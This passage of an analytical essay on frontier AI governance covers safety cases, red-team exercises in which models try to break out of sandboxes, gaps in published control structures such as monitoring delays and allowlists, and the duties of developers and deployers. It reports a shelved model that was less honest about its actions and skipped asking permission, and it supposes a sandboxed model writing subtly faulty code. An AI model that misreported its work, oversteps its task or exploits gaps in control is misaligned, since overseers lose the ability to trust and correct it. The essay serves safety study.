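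In September 2026, OpenAI set out how it would make a safety case for training a new model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if fully implemented. In a later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its public release.

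The same post describes how OpenAI looks for weaknesses in its research environment. It trains its most capable models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models then try to reach the internet, break through the security boundaries, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

These three goals are close to a list of hazards for one specific system, so this exercise is much more informative than a general category such as "loss of control". But an attacking team looks for ways to bring about a hazard that somebody has already named. It might not think of a model that stays inside its sandbox and writes subtly faulty code that an employee later copies into a company system.

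Actual use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees who tried a model designed for long-running tasks encountered new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI then paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. According to OpenAI, improving the model's results on those tests also made it safer in production.

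That is the company's own account, but it is believable, because a model that works for hours has more opportunities to do something unwanted than one that answers a single question. The account also supports assessing each use separately, since the model had been through OpenAI's general tests and the new failures appeared only when people gave it real work. An analysis of how employees would use the model might have predicted some of these failures, though we can't tell from OpenAI's account.

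### A developer analysed from its public documents

Outsiders can carry out part of this analysis too. Mylius (2025) applied STPA to frontier AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic frontier company whose employees use AI agents to write code. They focused on situations where people can no longer constrain, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

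The researchers analysed the company's governance with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, a method related to STPA. Engineers normally apply it to a document that explains how a planned system should work. AI companies don't publish such a document, so the researchers assembled one from safety frameworks, reports on individual models, and laws. For each control, they then asked who carries it out, what information that person or team receives, and how the control fits with the others.

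This produced about 50 items where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. The documents were fairly detailed about day-to-day controls, such as sandboxes, monitoring and code review, but much less so about who sets the policies and who coordinates the controls. Most of the items about day-to-day controls concerned whether a control was adequate, for example whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is too long for an agent that acts quickly.

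The researchers found no one named as responsible for four duties: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter, pausing or restricting the agents, and reporting incidents. The law already requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible for them.

Several automatic controls had a similar gap. For example, the documents describe a list of commands that agents may run without approval, but don't specify who writes it. Suppose employees add 50 exceptions over a year. A reviewer may approve each one as reasonable without anyone checking what an agent can do with all 50 together.

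The most striking gap was that the documents named someone with the authority to widen the scope of deployment, by allowing temporary use before an audit, but nobody with the authority to narrow it. A company with this arrangement could deploy an agent quickly and then lose time deciding who is allowed to stop it.

Carlucci and colleagues note that a duty with no publicly named holder may still have one inside the company. OpenAI restricted its long-running model in July 2026, so somebody there evidently had the authority to do so. They found that outsiders can't tell who has that authority, or whether that person would learn of a problem in time.

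A document that names who is responsible may not help much either. The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in the United States and another responsible in the EU. The EU company's board oversees systemic risk there. A regulator can see from this which company to contact, but an engineer who sees an agent misbehaving at night needs to know which person or team can shut it down. For more on deployment decisions, the framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

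The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They worked at a high level of abstraction and had no data on how any company operates. Other analysts using the same documents could have drawn the controls differently and found different gaps. The researchers used a language model to help analyse the documents, although they reviewed its output. They declined to rank their findings, because public documents contain too little information to estimate severity or likelihood.

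An analysis that combines several companies' documents does not describe any real company, and a control that one developer publishes could hide its absence at another. The findings are therefore best used as questions for a particular developer, who could answer most of them in an afternoon by naming the people responsible.

### What developers and deployers need from each other

A model developer can fully analyse the systems it runs, including its training environment, its employees' agents, its release process and any products it sells. If it sold a calendar agent, it would need to analyse that agent as thoroughly as any other seller would. For products that other companies build, it can analyse only what its model contributes.

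The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the model to use, has to analyse everything else. This work is often split between two organisations, such as the software company that makes the calendar agent and the office that installs it. The maker chooses the tools and the instructions, while the office knows what its staff put in their calendars. A provider of a high-risk system in the EU has its own risk management duties under Article 9 of the AI Act, and it could not meet them just by citing the model developer's tests.

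Aviation has a similar arrangement for engines, which are arguably a better comparison for a general-purpose model than whole aircraft are. US authorities certify engines separately, and an aircraft maker then has to show that the engine is safe as installed. This works because the engine maker can state the limits within which the engine performs. A language model's limits are much harder to state. Khlaaf and colleagues found that a single word in a request to Codex often determined whether its code was correct.

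The calendar leak shows why neither the developer nor the office can estimate the risk alone. In the earlier example, one in 50 emails followed a clash with a private event, and the model mentioned the event in one in 20 of those. The developer could measure how often the model mentions the event by giving it many invented calendars and asking it to explain a change. It could not measure how often clashes occur, because that depends on the office. The office can count its clashes but might need years of emails to measure reliably how often the model mentions the event. The developer also has no reason to run the test with invented calendars until someone tells it that calendar agents face this situation. Even then, the measured rate would be only a starting point, because the agent's instructions could change how the model behaves.

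| Question | Who is better placed to answer | What to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help somebody carry out a severe attack? | Developer | The result, and the requests that the model will refuse |
| How often does the model reveal a private fact when it has to explain something? | Developer | The rate, the model version and the test conditions |
| How often does that situation arise, and whom would it hurt? | Deployer | A description of the situation, without anyone's personal details |
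| Does the model ask before it goes beyond its task? | Developer | Test results for each version |
| What can the agent reach, and who approves its actions? | Deployer | Accidents and near misses that the model contributed to |
| Has the model changed? | Developer | Notice before the change takes effect |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned model, in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had done and at asking the user's permission before pressing on with a task. An office that relied on its agent to ask before moving a medical appointment would need to know if the agent's model had the second weakness.

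Developers have known for some time what information deployers need. The Codex paper recommended documenting the model's limitations, how much data the service records, and how much expertise a user needs to recognise a wrong answer. It also suggested saying whether anyone had certified the system for safety-critical work, in which fields and on what evidence. These details would help the calendar agent's maker more than a list of the model's possible harms, because the maker could compare each detail with its own design.

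A description of how the developer wants the model to behave is less useful on its own. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that developers increasingly publish such descriptions, and OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. If the specification says the model should respect privacy, the agent's maker learns what the developer intended but still needs to know how often the model falls short, and in what circumstances.

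OpenAI says it will decide at least every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and sooner if it has reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This schedule may be reasonable for catastrophic risks, but an office can't wait six months to learn that its agent has started giving longer explanations. This is another reason for the office to run its own test conflicts every week.

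Some information is too sensitive to publish, such as a list of the gaps in a developer's monitoring, which would help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers publish aggregate or redacted figures and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. A deployer could then rely on the auditor's conclusion without seeing the details, but would need to know which uses the auditor had considered.

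Developers also need reports from the people who use their models. The Codex paper recommended a channel through which users and others affected by a model could raise concerns directly with its developer. An office that finds a leaked appointment may blame the instructions it gave the model. If 50 offices report the same problem, the developer can see that the model tends to reveal private reasons when it explains a change, and can test the next version for this before release.
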